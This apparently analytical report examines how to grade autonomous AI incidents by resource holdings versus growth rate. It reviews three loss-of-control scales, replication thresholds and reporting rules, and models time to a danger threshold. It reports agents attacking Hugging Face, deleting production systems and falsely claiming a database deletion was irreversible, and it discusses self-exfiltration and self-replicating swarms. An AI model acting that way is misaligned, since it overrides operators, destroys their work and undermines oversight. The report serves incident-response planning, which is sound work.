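# Resource stocks versus growth rates in grading autonomous AI incidents

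## What an incident grade is for, and the two quantities it could use

An autonomous AI incident is an event in which an AI system acts, or uses resources, in ways that no responsible person approved. In July 2026, for example, about 700 AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long tasks on their own) joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, according to Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the episode with two other researchers. An AI system that behaves like this is called unsanctioned, and some unsanctioned systems accumulate computing power, money, more running copies of themselves, and access to other people's machines.

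An incident grade is a level on a scale, like a hurricane category, that gives responders a short way to say how serious an incident is. For a system that gathers resources, the grade could be based on how much the system holds now or how fast that amount is growing. Ranking the same incidents by these two quantities can give opposite orders.

Many autonomous incidents don't raise this problem because the system acquires no resources. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes one from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live system that customers depend on, and the service went down for 13 hours. The length of the outage and the number of customers affected would be a good basis for grading that incident. The paper also lists a pattern in which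 AI systems acquire resources or staying power beyond what their operators authorised. In those cases, the damage so far may be a poor guide to future damage.

### What a grade decides

A grade has consequences only through the decisions people tie to it, such as who is told about an incident. By September 26, 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In the same week, Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that researchers had found further, previously undisclosed attacks, some of them on Australian government sites. An agreed scale could fix in advance the level at which victims, regulators or the public must be told, and so depend less on the developer's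 own view of how serious the incident is. As Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research note, California's Senate Bill 53 already requires developers of frontier models to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control, a contested term.

A grade can also determine who responds to an incident. Stix and colleagues place their least serious group of incidents below the level of economic damage at which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treat an event as national. A natural reading is that the company and its customers deal with incidents below that level and the government steps in above it.

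Some responses to an incident are also far more drastic than others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible responses to a hostile AI system into three classes. The lowest includes closer monitoring, isolating the system and sending other AI systems against it. In the second, authorities shut down parts of the network and cut off computing power, in coordination with other countries. In the highest, they shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity and industrial production, and accept catastrophic side effects because the alternative is worse. Gruetzemacher expects any incident in the upper two classes to do extreme harm to society, partly through the incident and partly through the response. So grading an incident too high can do great harm, and grading it too low can delay the call to the people with the power to act.

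The two decisions are linked. Gruetzemacher argues that the severe measures against a hostile system require a framework for authorising them at the level of national security. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, the same framework relies on circuit-breakers that engineers install beforehand. These work automatically, like trading halts on a stock exchange, so nobody has to meet to approve them. Gruetzemacher also warns that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. In those cases, a grade is useful only if people have agreed beforehand what each level triggers.

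Somebody has to assign the grade while the incident is still running, with only partial information. This requires an estimate of what the system could do next, whereas a grade assigned afterward can simply add up the harm. The resources the system holds and their growth rate are both evidence for that estimate.

### Loss of control

The worst incidents that a scale has to cover are called loss of control, a term people use for very different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts, reserves it for scenarios where one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining ...". The report discusses the misbehaviour of present-day systems separately, under reliability. It also notes that loss-of-control scenarios differ in how severe and widespread the effects are, and in how quickly they appear.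 Gruetzemacher adopts the report's definition because it confines the subject to catastrophes, but concedes that other frameworks for responding to such incidents define the term more broadly.

Some definitions of loss of control are much broader. Stix and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus. They quote researchers at the policy institute RAND, who describe situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further and includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions or operate beyond the scope their designers or operators intended. The Amazon agent that deleted a production environment would arguably qualify. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one researcher describes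 loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening", which involves no runaway system.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also used the phrase loosely when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). A company that lost control in the strict sense that many times would probably not still be running tests.

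The two usages differ so much that an incident count is hard to interpret without knowing which one it follows. In a June 2026 paper, Bollinger and colleagues credit a monitoring project called the Loss of Control Observatory with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents. They also write that they could not validate their detection frameworks against real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to worrying behaviour by AI systems in everyday use and the second refers to something much closer to the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition.

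The strict definition is the better one for grading, since it at least names an outcome that everybody wants to avoid. But it depends on how hard it would be to regain control, so by the time anyone can apply it with confidence, the easy ways of regaining control are gone. A scale that reserved serious action for confirmed loss of control would trigger that action too late to be much use. Responders need a measure of how close an incident is to loss of control and how fast it is getting there.

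### Holdings, growth and the danger threshold

Holdings, or the resource stock, are the resources that an unsanctioned AI system controls at one moment: computing power, money, running copies, accounts and access. The growth rate is the proportion by which holdings increase per unit of time, after subtracting losses such as machines that defenders take back. It is often easier to understand as a doubling time than as a percentage per day. The doubling time is how long holdings would take to double at the current growth rate. That rate may not last, since a system that doubled its holdings yesterday may find nothing left to take tomorrow.

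Different kinds of holdings are hard to combine into a single total. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI system with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources for itself, while a customer-service chatbot cannot, even if the two run on identical hardware. Counting only one kind of resource, such as chips, avoids the problem but ignores everything else.

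An incident's severity is how bad it is, in harm done or in harm the system could do. Its urgency is how soon people must act to keep it from getting worse. An incident can easily be high in one and low in the other. Suppose one AI system has emptied a company's bank accounts and then stopped, and another has just begun to copy itself from machine to machine but has so far harmed nobody. The first incident is more severe, judged by harm done. The second may be more urgent, because an hour's delay might matter a good deal there but would change little in the first.

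I think it is roughly half right to say that holdings indicate severity, that the growth rate indicates urgency, and that each measure is useful for a different question.

Severity and urgency each depend on both resource stocks and growth rates. Severity includes the harm a system could do, and what it could do next week depends on how much it gains this week. Urgency also depends on current holdings, because a system already close to a dangerous size needs little growth to reach it.

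A system reaches a dangerous size when its holdings pass the danger threshold, the level beyond which stopping it becomes far harder or the possible harm far greater. The change may be gradual, and any single figure for the threshold is a simplification. The threshold also depends heavily on how capable the system is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related difficulty with capabilities. Experts struggle to say how capable a model must be before it is likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory.

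A war game gives some idea of how low the threshold might be for a very capable system. The post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts an exercise in Washington, D.C., whose players included AI researchers and former government officials. The AI in the game conspicuously went rogue, and the players took a few months to have its servers unplugged around the world. By then a superintelligent system was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. The exercise is evidence only of what some well-informed people believe about a system assumed to be far cleverer than they are. But if they are right, a ranking by resources held would have put that system near the bottom.

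### Three invented cases

Three invented cases show how the two measures can conflict. In each, an unsanctioned AI system's only resources are GPUs, the chips that run AI, and the danger threshold is 6,400 GPUs. This threshold is illustrative, not an estimate of where danger begins.

| Case | GPUs held now | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 90 days |
| B | 100 | 1 day |
| C | 100 | 90 days |

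Ranking the cases by holdings puts A first, with B and C tied behind it. Ranking them by growth rate puts B first, with A and C tied. Case C is included to show what each measure misses. An official who looks only at holdings has no reason to treat B differently from C, although B is doubling daily and C will hardly change this week. Growth rate alone doesn't distinguish A from C, although A has far more computing power to do harm with today.

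Each order has some merit. Case A could do the most damage now, and measuring its holdings requires no forecast. Case B is the most likely to have changed by the time a committee has met, but only if its growth continues. The time each system would take to reach the danger threshold depends on its holdings, its doubling time and the threshold, so neither column of the table is enough on its own to calculate it. Should holdings, growth rate or both determine who is told about an incident, who acts and how drastic the action may be?

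## What current scales and reporting rules measure

Three scales for AI loss of control have appeared since November 2025, from Apollo Research, the Institute for Security and Technology, and Gruetzemacher. Apollo's scale depends on economic loss, the Institute's mainly on how widespread a behaviour is, and Gruetzemacher's on how drastic a response an incident merits. None uses a growth rate or ties a level to a quantity of computing power, money or copies, though a few of their criteria come close.

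### Counting how widespread a behaviour is

The Institute's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows its method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. Cold War analysts used this method to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. The AI version has seven signs, called indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of an unintended goal) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

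| Level | Main criteria | Holdings or growth? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators observed in research, testing or real use | Neither |
| 1, low | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests | Neither |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator | Neither |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators together; behaviours becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated | A trend in behaviour, but no rate |
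| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to operate outside their intended limits | Neither |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and corrections ineffective, with harm at scale; or a system acting on its own misaligned goals, with cascading effects | Neither |

The definition of unauthorised resource acquisition concerns the kind of act, not the amount acquired. It covers reaching restricted tools or networks, gaining extra permissions, manipulating people into helping, and taking data out to build a lasting capability elsewhere. An AI system shows this indicator whether it takes one server without permission or 3,000. The suggested evidence, such as unexpected network connections, would show that something had happened but not necessarily how much the system now had.

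The levels, from 1 to 4, rise mostly with the number of places where a behaviour turns up. The scale is closer to a national terrorism threat level, which the paper cites as a precedent, than to a grade for one incident. If a thousand customer-service chatbots each tried and failed to obtain a permission they shouldn't have, this could count as a widespread pattern, even though the chatbots would have gained nothing. A single system with 3,200 stolen GPUs could be an isolated incident at Level 2.

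The Level 3 criterion, under which behaviours that used to be sporadic become more frequent or more coordinated, is the closest to a growth rate. But it describes growth in behaviour, possibly across many unrelated systems, rather than growth in a system's resources, and the paper gives no rate or period for it. The two kinds of growth could coincide if one system copied itself into many organisations and each new victim counted as a new incident. The paper doesn't explain where one incident ends and the next begins.

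The levels are hard to apply to a single event. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But they also link this pattern of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the Level 4 criteria include concealment, measurable harm and the presence of three indicators in a single case. Semicolons and "and/or" connect the criteria, so it's unclear how many an incident has to meet. However many are required, the resources the agent holds don't affect the incident's level.

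Verma gave a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview with the authors: the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. This is close to a danger threshold. Both holdings and growth should affect the answer, since many copies are harder to remove than one and fast growth leaves less time to remove them. However, the framework doesn't require anyone to measure either. The authors do warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be running at scale, and that at critical levels the window between detection and intervention may be too short for containment.

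### Grading by economic loss

Apollo's taxonomy has three degrees. Stix and colleagues call an event a Deviation if it causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

Two properties are supposed to determine the degree. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set off, but not repairing the damage already done. Persistence could in principle capture some of what holdings capture. For example, if two systems had done equal damage so far, the one with copies on a hundred machines would be harder to stop.

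In practice, both properties come from the same number. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic loss. They then used each estimate for severity and again for persistence, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Every doubling of the loss adds about two points, so an event whose cost doubled daily would gain about two points a day. On any given day, it would score the same as an event that had cost as much and then stopped.

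One argument for using economic loss as a proxy for persistence is that events that take longer to stop tend to cost more, as blackouts and recessions do. This is reasonable for an event that has finished, but it works much less well for a system that is still gathering resources, because most of the loss has not yet occurred.

Bounded loss of control begins at $1.4 billion. This boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Choosing that lower figure, with the same adjustment, would have put the boundary at about 55 points. Stix and colleagues don't present any of their boundaries as exact. The category is also very wide, since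 the upper end of the scale is nearly 400,000 times $1.4 billion.

Stix and colleagues recognise that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which the world is already on course for disaster but the harm hasn't appeared yet. They write that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. This is the closest their report comes to a danger threshold for resource holdings, but it describes the condition of a whole society, has no number attached, and isn't part of the three-degree scale.

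Apollo places the Replit deletion in the lowest degree of its scale, Deviation, but the same event arguably sits near the top of the Institute's scale.

### Grading by the response an incident merits

Gruetzemacher's three classes grade incidents by the response they merit. An incident is Class 0 if it doesn't merit significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, which roughly means that people can deal with it by disrupting no more than one data centre. Class 1 incidents merit significant restrictions, and Class 2 incidents merit a widespread emergency shutdown. Gruetzemacher concedes that the lines between the classes are blurry, but intends them to mark differences of roughly an order of magnitude.

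The class is defined by the response, which makes it useful in practice but somewhat circular. Responders can't use it to decide how drastic their response should be, because they would have to know that already to assign the class. They first need some other description of the incident, and Gruetzemacher offers two grids for this purpose.

For AI systems that intentionally undermine human control, the grid combines strategic capability with entrenchment, meaning how deeply the system has embedded itself in critical infrastructure. Entrenchment is related to holdings but distinct from them, since a system with a foothold in the controls of a power grid could be more entrenched than one with thousands of rented GPUs. For accidents, the grid keeps entrenchment but replaces capability with speed (how fast events unfold) and coupling (how tightly the systems involved depend on one another).

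So speed is an axis for accidents but not for hostile systems. This is odd because an AI system that copies itself to avoid shutdown would count as hostile, and its growth rate could matter a great deal. Speed in Gruetzemacher's sense also isn't a growth rate. A flash crash among trading systems is very fast, but none of the systems needs to accumulate resources for it to happen.

One of the hostile scenarios does involve time. Gruetzemacher calls it the self-exfiltration window, a short, urgent phase in which a highly capable system has become independent but hasn't yet spread or built backups. The window's length should depend on how quickly the system gains machines, but Gruetzemacher gives no rate or duration. In another scenario, a swarm of modestly capable agents replicate themselves across cloud services and consumer devices, and their number and spread make them hard to eradicate.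 This is perhaps the clearest case in any of the three scales where the number of copies contributes to the danger, although Gruetzemacher doesn't specify how many copies make a swarm.

### The three invented cases on these scales

Case A held 3,200 GPUs and doubled every 90 days. Cases B and C each held 100 GPUs, but B doubled every day and C every 90 days. A plausible reading of each scale gives the following grades.

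| Case | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 2, 3 or 4 | Deviation, by loss so far | Class 0 or 1 |
| B | Level 2, 3 or 4 | Deviation, by loss so far | Class 0 or 1 |
| C | Level 2, 3 or 4 | Deviation, by loss so far | Class 0 or 1 |

On the Institute's scale, each case is at least Level 2, an isolated incident in real use. If the system also resists shutdown, it shows two indicators and could reach Level 3. Level 4 is possible if the owners' loss of their GPUs counts as measurable harm. Case B might move up the scale faster than Case C as it reaches new victims, but only if each victim counts as a separate incident.

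Apollo's scale gives a firmer answer if only the loss so far counts. A would reach $1.4 billion through the loss of its GPUs alone only if each GPU accounted for more than $400,000, far above the price of a chip. B might rank above the others if expected future loss counts. But Stix and colleagues built their taxonomy from the outcomes of completed scenarios and give no rule for grading an incident that is still running.

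For Gruetzemacher's classes, the location of the GPUs may matter more than their number. If all 3,200 of A's GPUs are in one data centre, its operator could cut them off, and A is in Class 0. If B's 100 GPUs are scattered among a hundred companies in several countries, stopping them could require restrictions on networks, which would put B in Class 1. The same is true of C, so the classes don't separate a system that doubles daily from one that barely grows. The invented cases also don't specify how capable each system is, which Gruetzemacher's grid for hostile systems requires.

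### Replication as a capability threshold

AI developers apply their own frameworks before an incident occurs. These set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company commits to adding safeguards or holding back a model. One threshold used to be autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. This ability is directly relevant to growth because it gives a system a way to keep multiplying.

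Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stricter security and deployment safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.0, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, from February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) doesn't mention restoring the replication threshold in its description of the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.3. Version 3.4 has been the current policy since July 8, 2026.

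OpenAI made a similar change in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category, the company's label for areas that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. Air and colleagues point out that replication therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

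Both changes had critics. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post, calls it unsettling that Anthropic substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold without explaining why. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that it is hopeless to defend only against threats one can describe in detail, particularly when the threat is autonomous replication. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a whole, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice.

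Losing the replication threshold matters less for grading incidents than it may seem, because the threshold recorded only whether a model could copy itself, not how many copies existed or how fast they multiplied. A model could pass it and never make a copy. But testing for the ability would still help responders in the first hours of an incident by showing whether rapid growth was possible. Companies can still run such tests, but they no longer have to act on the results as their earlier policies required.

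An incident can also be evidence about capability. In July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, safety researchers told Nolan, a reporter at *Fortune*, that the models might have crossed into one of OpenAI's most serious risk categories. That would be a judgement about what the models could do, regardless of the resources they held at the time.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet the company's legal obligations, still covers resource acquisition. It sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk. Tier 1 models can finish complex tasks but fall short of expert humans, and they deceive only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. Tier 2 models work at about the level of an expert and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. Tier 3 models outperform the best experts on most complex projects and operate alone for long periods.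 One Tier 3 example is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to a positive growth rate after losses to defenders. However, the framework treats this as an ability that a model either has or lacks, and specifies no amount or period. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

One developer, Anthropic, does use a rate as a threshold, though for AI progress rather than holdings. Its policy sets the threshold at AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which the company originally explained as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this means progress in overall AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold. The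 company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

The episode suggests that a rate threshold is workable but requires a lot of judgement. Anthropic had years of its own records, while people responding to an unsanctioned system might have only a few days of incomplete data.

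### What triggers a report

Developers can rewrite their own frameworks, unlike the laws that build on them. According to GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

OpenAI's governance framework describes how the company understands its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Under the framework, loss of control includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An AI system that took over other people's computers might therefore count as a loss of control before it had injured anyone.

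But the duty to assess a risk is separate from the duty to report an incident. OpenAI says it investigates an incident, compares it with the reporting criteria in the applicable laws, and notifies the authorities within the required deadlines. The framework doesn't list those criteria or deadlines. Whether a company must report accumulation without harm depends on how each law defines an incident, not on the figures for deaths and damage in OpenAI's risk definition. OpenAI also has an internal plan for grading an incident's severity, but the framework doesn't give the plan's severity levels, so readers can't tell from the framework whether holdings or growth affect the grade.

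The EU Code's wording is ambiguous about accumulation. It defines loss-of-control risks as risks that arise when humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this could cover a system that quietly gathers GPUs and does nothing else. Stix and colleagues favour a narrower reading, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. That reading would probably exclude Case C.

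Case B is harder to classify. The Code also requires that a systemic risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", the network of businesses that build on a model. This phrase refers to how far a risk could spread, not how fast, so a system doesn't qualify just because it doubles every day.

The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal has the widest definition. Cases A, B and C would all qualify as soon as each system took its first GPU. The bill would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. Its definition has the advantage of applying before any damage occurs, but it would give the department no basis for deciding which of the three systems to worry about first.

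## From doubling time to the time left for intervention

Cases A, B and C can all receive the same grade on each of the three existing scales, but they differ in how long each system would need to reach the danger threshold of 6,400 GPUs. Subtracting the response time from that figure gives the intervention window, which is how long responders could wait before starting and still finish in time.

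### Time to the threshold

Suppose a system now holds S₀ GPUs and its holdings double every D days. After t days, t/D doublings have taken place, so it holds

S(t) = S₀ × 2^(t/D)

The system reaches the threshold, S*, when 2^(t/D) equals S*/S₀. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides and multiplying by D gives the time to the threshold, T:

T = D × log₂(S*/S₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Case A needs one, from 3,200 GPUs to 6,400. Cases B and C each need six, from 100 GPUs to 6,400.

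The response time runs from the start of measurement to effective action. Suppose it is 14 days, a figure as invented as the threshold.

| Case | Doublings left | Time to threshold | Intervention window | GPUs on day 14 if growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 days | 76 days | 3,564 |
| B | 6 | 6 days | −8 days | 1,638,400 |
| C | 6 | 540 days | 526 days | 111 |

B's window is negative because the system passes the threshold on day 6, and the response doesn't take effect until day 14 even if it starts immediately. Responders have to act faster than planned or slow the growth while they prepare.

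The window for intervention is shortest for B, then A, then C. The fastest-growing system doesn't always have the shortest window, though. A system with 6,000 GPUs that doubled every 30 days would reach the threshold in less than three days, sooner than B.

### When holdings matter more than growth

Doubling a system's holdings removes one of the remaining doublings, so T falls by one doubling time. Halving the doubling time halves T. Doubling B's holdings would cut its time to the threshold from six days to five, while halving its doubling time to half a day would cut it to three. For C, doubling the holdings would cut the time from 540 days to 450, and halving the doubling time would cut it to 270.

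For A, by contrast, doubling the holdings would take away more time than halving the doubling time. It would put A at the threshold today, 90 days sooner, whereas halving the doubling time would bring the threshold forward by only 45 days. The two changes take away the same amount of time when exactly two doublings remain. With more than two left, responders lose more time if they have missed a halving of the doubling time than if they have missed half of the GPUs, and with fewer than two left they lose less.

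Nobody knows where the threshold is, but this uncertainty affects B's timeline far less than A's or C's. If the threshold were ten times higher, at 64,000 GPUs, each system would need about 3.3 more doublings. B would gain only 3.3 days, which would still leave too little time for a 14-day response, while A and C would each gain about 300 days. Responders who disagree tenfold about the threshold could therefore still agree that B is urgent, though they would have much more reason to disagree about A.

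By the same formula, a response can still succeed if it starts before the system's holdings exceed S* ÷ 2^(response time ÷ D). With a 14-day response, that limit is about 5,746 GPUs for a system that doubles every 90 days and 0.4 of a GPU for one that doubles daily. The response to the faster system would have to start before it had taken any GPUs, so no single trigger expressed in GPUs suits both systems.

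### What a delay costs

During any delay, holdings grow by a factor of 2^(delay/D). A one-day delay doubles B's holdings and adds less than 1% to A's or C's. The same factor applies to old data, so a count that is three days out of date understates B's holdings by a factor of eight and C's by about 2%.

Over 14 days, A and C grow by a factor of 1.11 and B by a factor of 16,384. B would then hold about 1.6 million GPUs, and ten days later 1.7 billion, which is more AI chips than exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. B doubles roughly 180 times as fast as that, and even A and C double twice as fast.

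No real supply of chips would let B grow 16,384-fold in two weeks. B would run out of GPUs it could reach, and its growth would slow well before then.

### Growth that runs into a ceiling

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes about AI capabilities rather than stolen chips, but the mathematics carries over. Exponential growth is often a good model for the start of a process that later levels off. The standard way to describe the levelling off is to subtract a term that starts small and grows with the square of the holdings:

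rate of gain = kS − kS²/K

Here k is the growth rate with unlimited supply and K is the ceiling, the most the system could ever hold. When S is far below K, the subtracted term hardly matters and the growth looks exponential. When S reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The result is the S-shaped logistic curve, and the time to the threshold becomes

T = D × log₂[(S*/S₀) × (K − S₀)/(K − S*)]

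where D is the doubling time the system would have with unlimited supply.

If B could reach at most 100,000 GPUs, it would take 6.1 days to get to the threshold instead of 6. A ceiling of 10,000 would raise that to 7.5 days, and a ceiling of 7,000 to 9.5 days. If the ceiling were 6,400 or lower, B would never pass the threshold.

Whether the exponential formula is good enough depends on what responders want to know. With a ceiling of 10,000 GPUs, B would hold about 9,940 on day 14, and the exponential forecast of 1.6 million would be 165 times too high. But the forecast of when B reaches the threshold would be off by only a day and a half. Exponential growth can't last, but the ceiling gives responders little extra time unless it is close to the threshold or below it. Responders may also not know the ceiling, since it depends on which machines the system can get into.

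### Growth by a fixed amount

Another system starts with 100 GPUs and gains 100 every day, however many it already has. After one day it has 200, like B. But it needs 63 days to reach 6,400, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before: 1 day, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

| Growth from 100 GPUs | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 14 | Reaches 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Case B) | 200 | 400 | 800 | 6,400 | 1,638,400 | Day 6 |
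| Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 | 198 | 388 | 748 | 3,926 | 9,940 | Day 7.5 |
| Linear, 100 a day | 200 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,500 | Day 63 |

Someone who measured the linear system on day 1 would calculate a doubling time of one day and conclude that five days were left, when there were actually 62. Two more days of counting would reveal the mistake, since B would have 800 GPUs on day 3 and the linear system 400, but by then B would have completed three of its six doublings. The logistic system is harder to distinguish from B because on day 3 it is only about 7% lower, well within the error of most counts possible during an incident.

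Knowing how a system acquires its GPUs may help more than another day of data. Growth is exponential when the gains depend on what the system already has, as when every copy goes looking for machines to run further copies. It is linear when they don't, as when a system rents GPUs with a fixed daily income. Ord covers both with one equation that is common in economics:

rate of gain = k × S^p

Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1. Values in between give growth between the two, which would fit a system whose copies increasingly interfere with each other. A system can also move from one pattern to another. Ord notes that a cap on how much a process can gain per unit of time makes its growth linear. A cloud provider that limited new GPUs per day would have this effect.

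### Growth that speeds up

When p is above 1, the doubling time gets shorter. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year, and in the model the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. But Ord argues that each cycle of such a feedback loop takes some minimum time, and once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth may return to a fast exponential.

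The time before that limit can still matter. If C's first doubling took 90 days and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, C would reach the threshold after 177 days instead of 540. For the first 90 days, it would look just as it does now.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI research that is accelerated by AI, with improvements arriving at random. In one illustration, every improvement doubles capability, and each doubling takes on average about 24% less time than the one before. The expected time until modelled capability becomes infinite is then 4.2 times the current doubling time, but there is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.1 times. A response that takes 12 months therefore has to start while the current doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Responders who wait until growth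 looks alarming may start too late.

They also couldn't easily tell that growth was accelerating. Li and colleagues prove that even an ideal observer, who knew the starting rate and the exact time of every doubling, would need at least six doublings to distinguish this acceleration from steady growth with error rates of no more than 5%. Growing from 100 GPUs to the threshold takes six doublings in total. The numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they concern AI capability, but a doubling time measured over two or three doublings is clearly weak evidence about whether the next one will be shorter. Using a different argument, Ord similarly concludes that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a process will explode, because growth much later on can make up for slow growth now.

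### Taking resources back

The doubling time in the formula is a net figure, after losses. It helps to separate the two sides. If gains alone would double a system's holdings every G days, and removal alone would halve them every H days, then

1/D = 1/G − 1/H

Holdings grow while H is longer than G, stay level when they are equal, and shrink when H is shorter. Suppose B's gains alone would double its holdings every day (G = 1 day) and defenders alone would halve them every two days (H = 2 days). B's holdings would then double every two days and reach the threshold on day 12, still before a 14-day response. To delay the threshold to day 14, defenders would have to start immediately and halve B's holdings every 1.75 days.

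Epidemiologists use the same condition. In *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, Dushoff and Park (2021) measure the speed of a control measure on the same scale as the disease's growth rate, and show that the disease can't spread if the control measure is at least as fast. In their Covid-19 example, cases double every three days without intervention. Case B grows three times as fast, so finding and removing its GPUs would have to be three times as fast as finding and isolating those patients.

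Merely stopping A from growing is much easier. A gains about 25 GPUs a day, so defenders would have to take back that many each day. For C, less than one a day would be enough. For B, they would have to take back 100 on the first day, or 200 on the second if nobody acted on the first.

This matters because defenders often have a fixed capacity. Suppose they can take back 500 GPUs from B at the end of each day, after its holdings have doubled. If they start when B has 400, it has 300 left after one day and 100 after two, and they take back the rest on the third. If they start a day later, when B has 800, it has 1,100 after one day, 1,700 after two and 2,900 after three. The same daily effort no longer ends the incident and only delays the threshold by less than two days.

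### The reproduction number

The boundary between growth and decline is more familiar as a reproduction number of one, which Dushoff and Park show is the same threshold as a growth rate of zero. The reproduction number is the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one produces. Each generation is larger than the last when this number is above one and smaller when it is below one.

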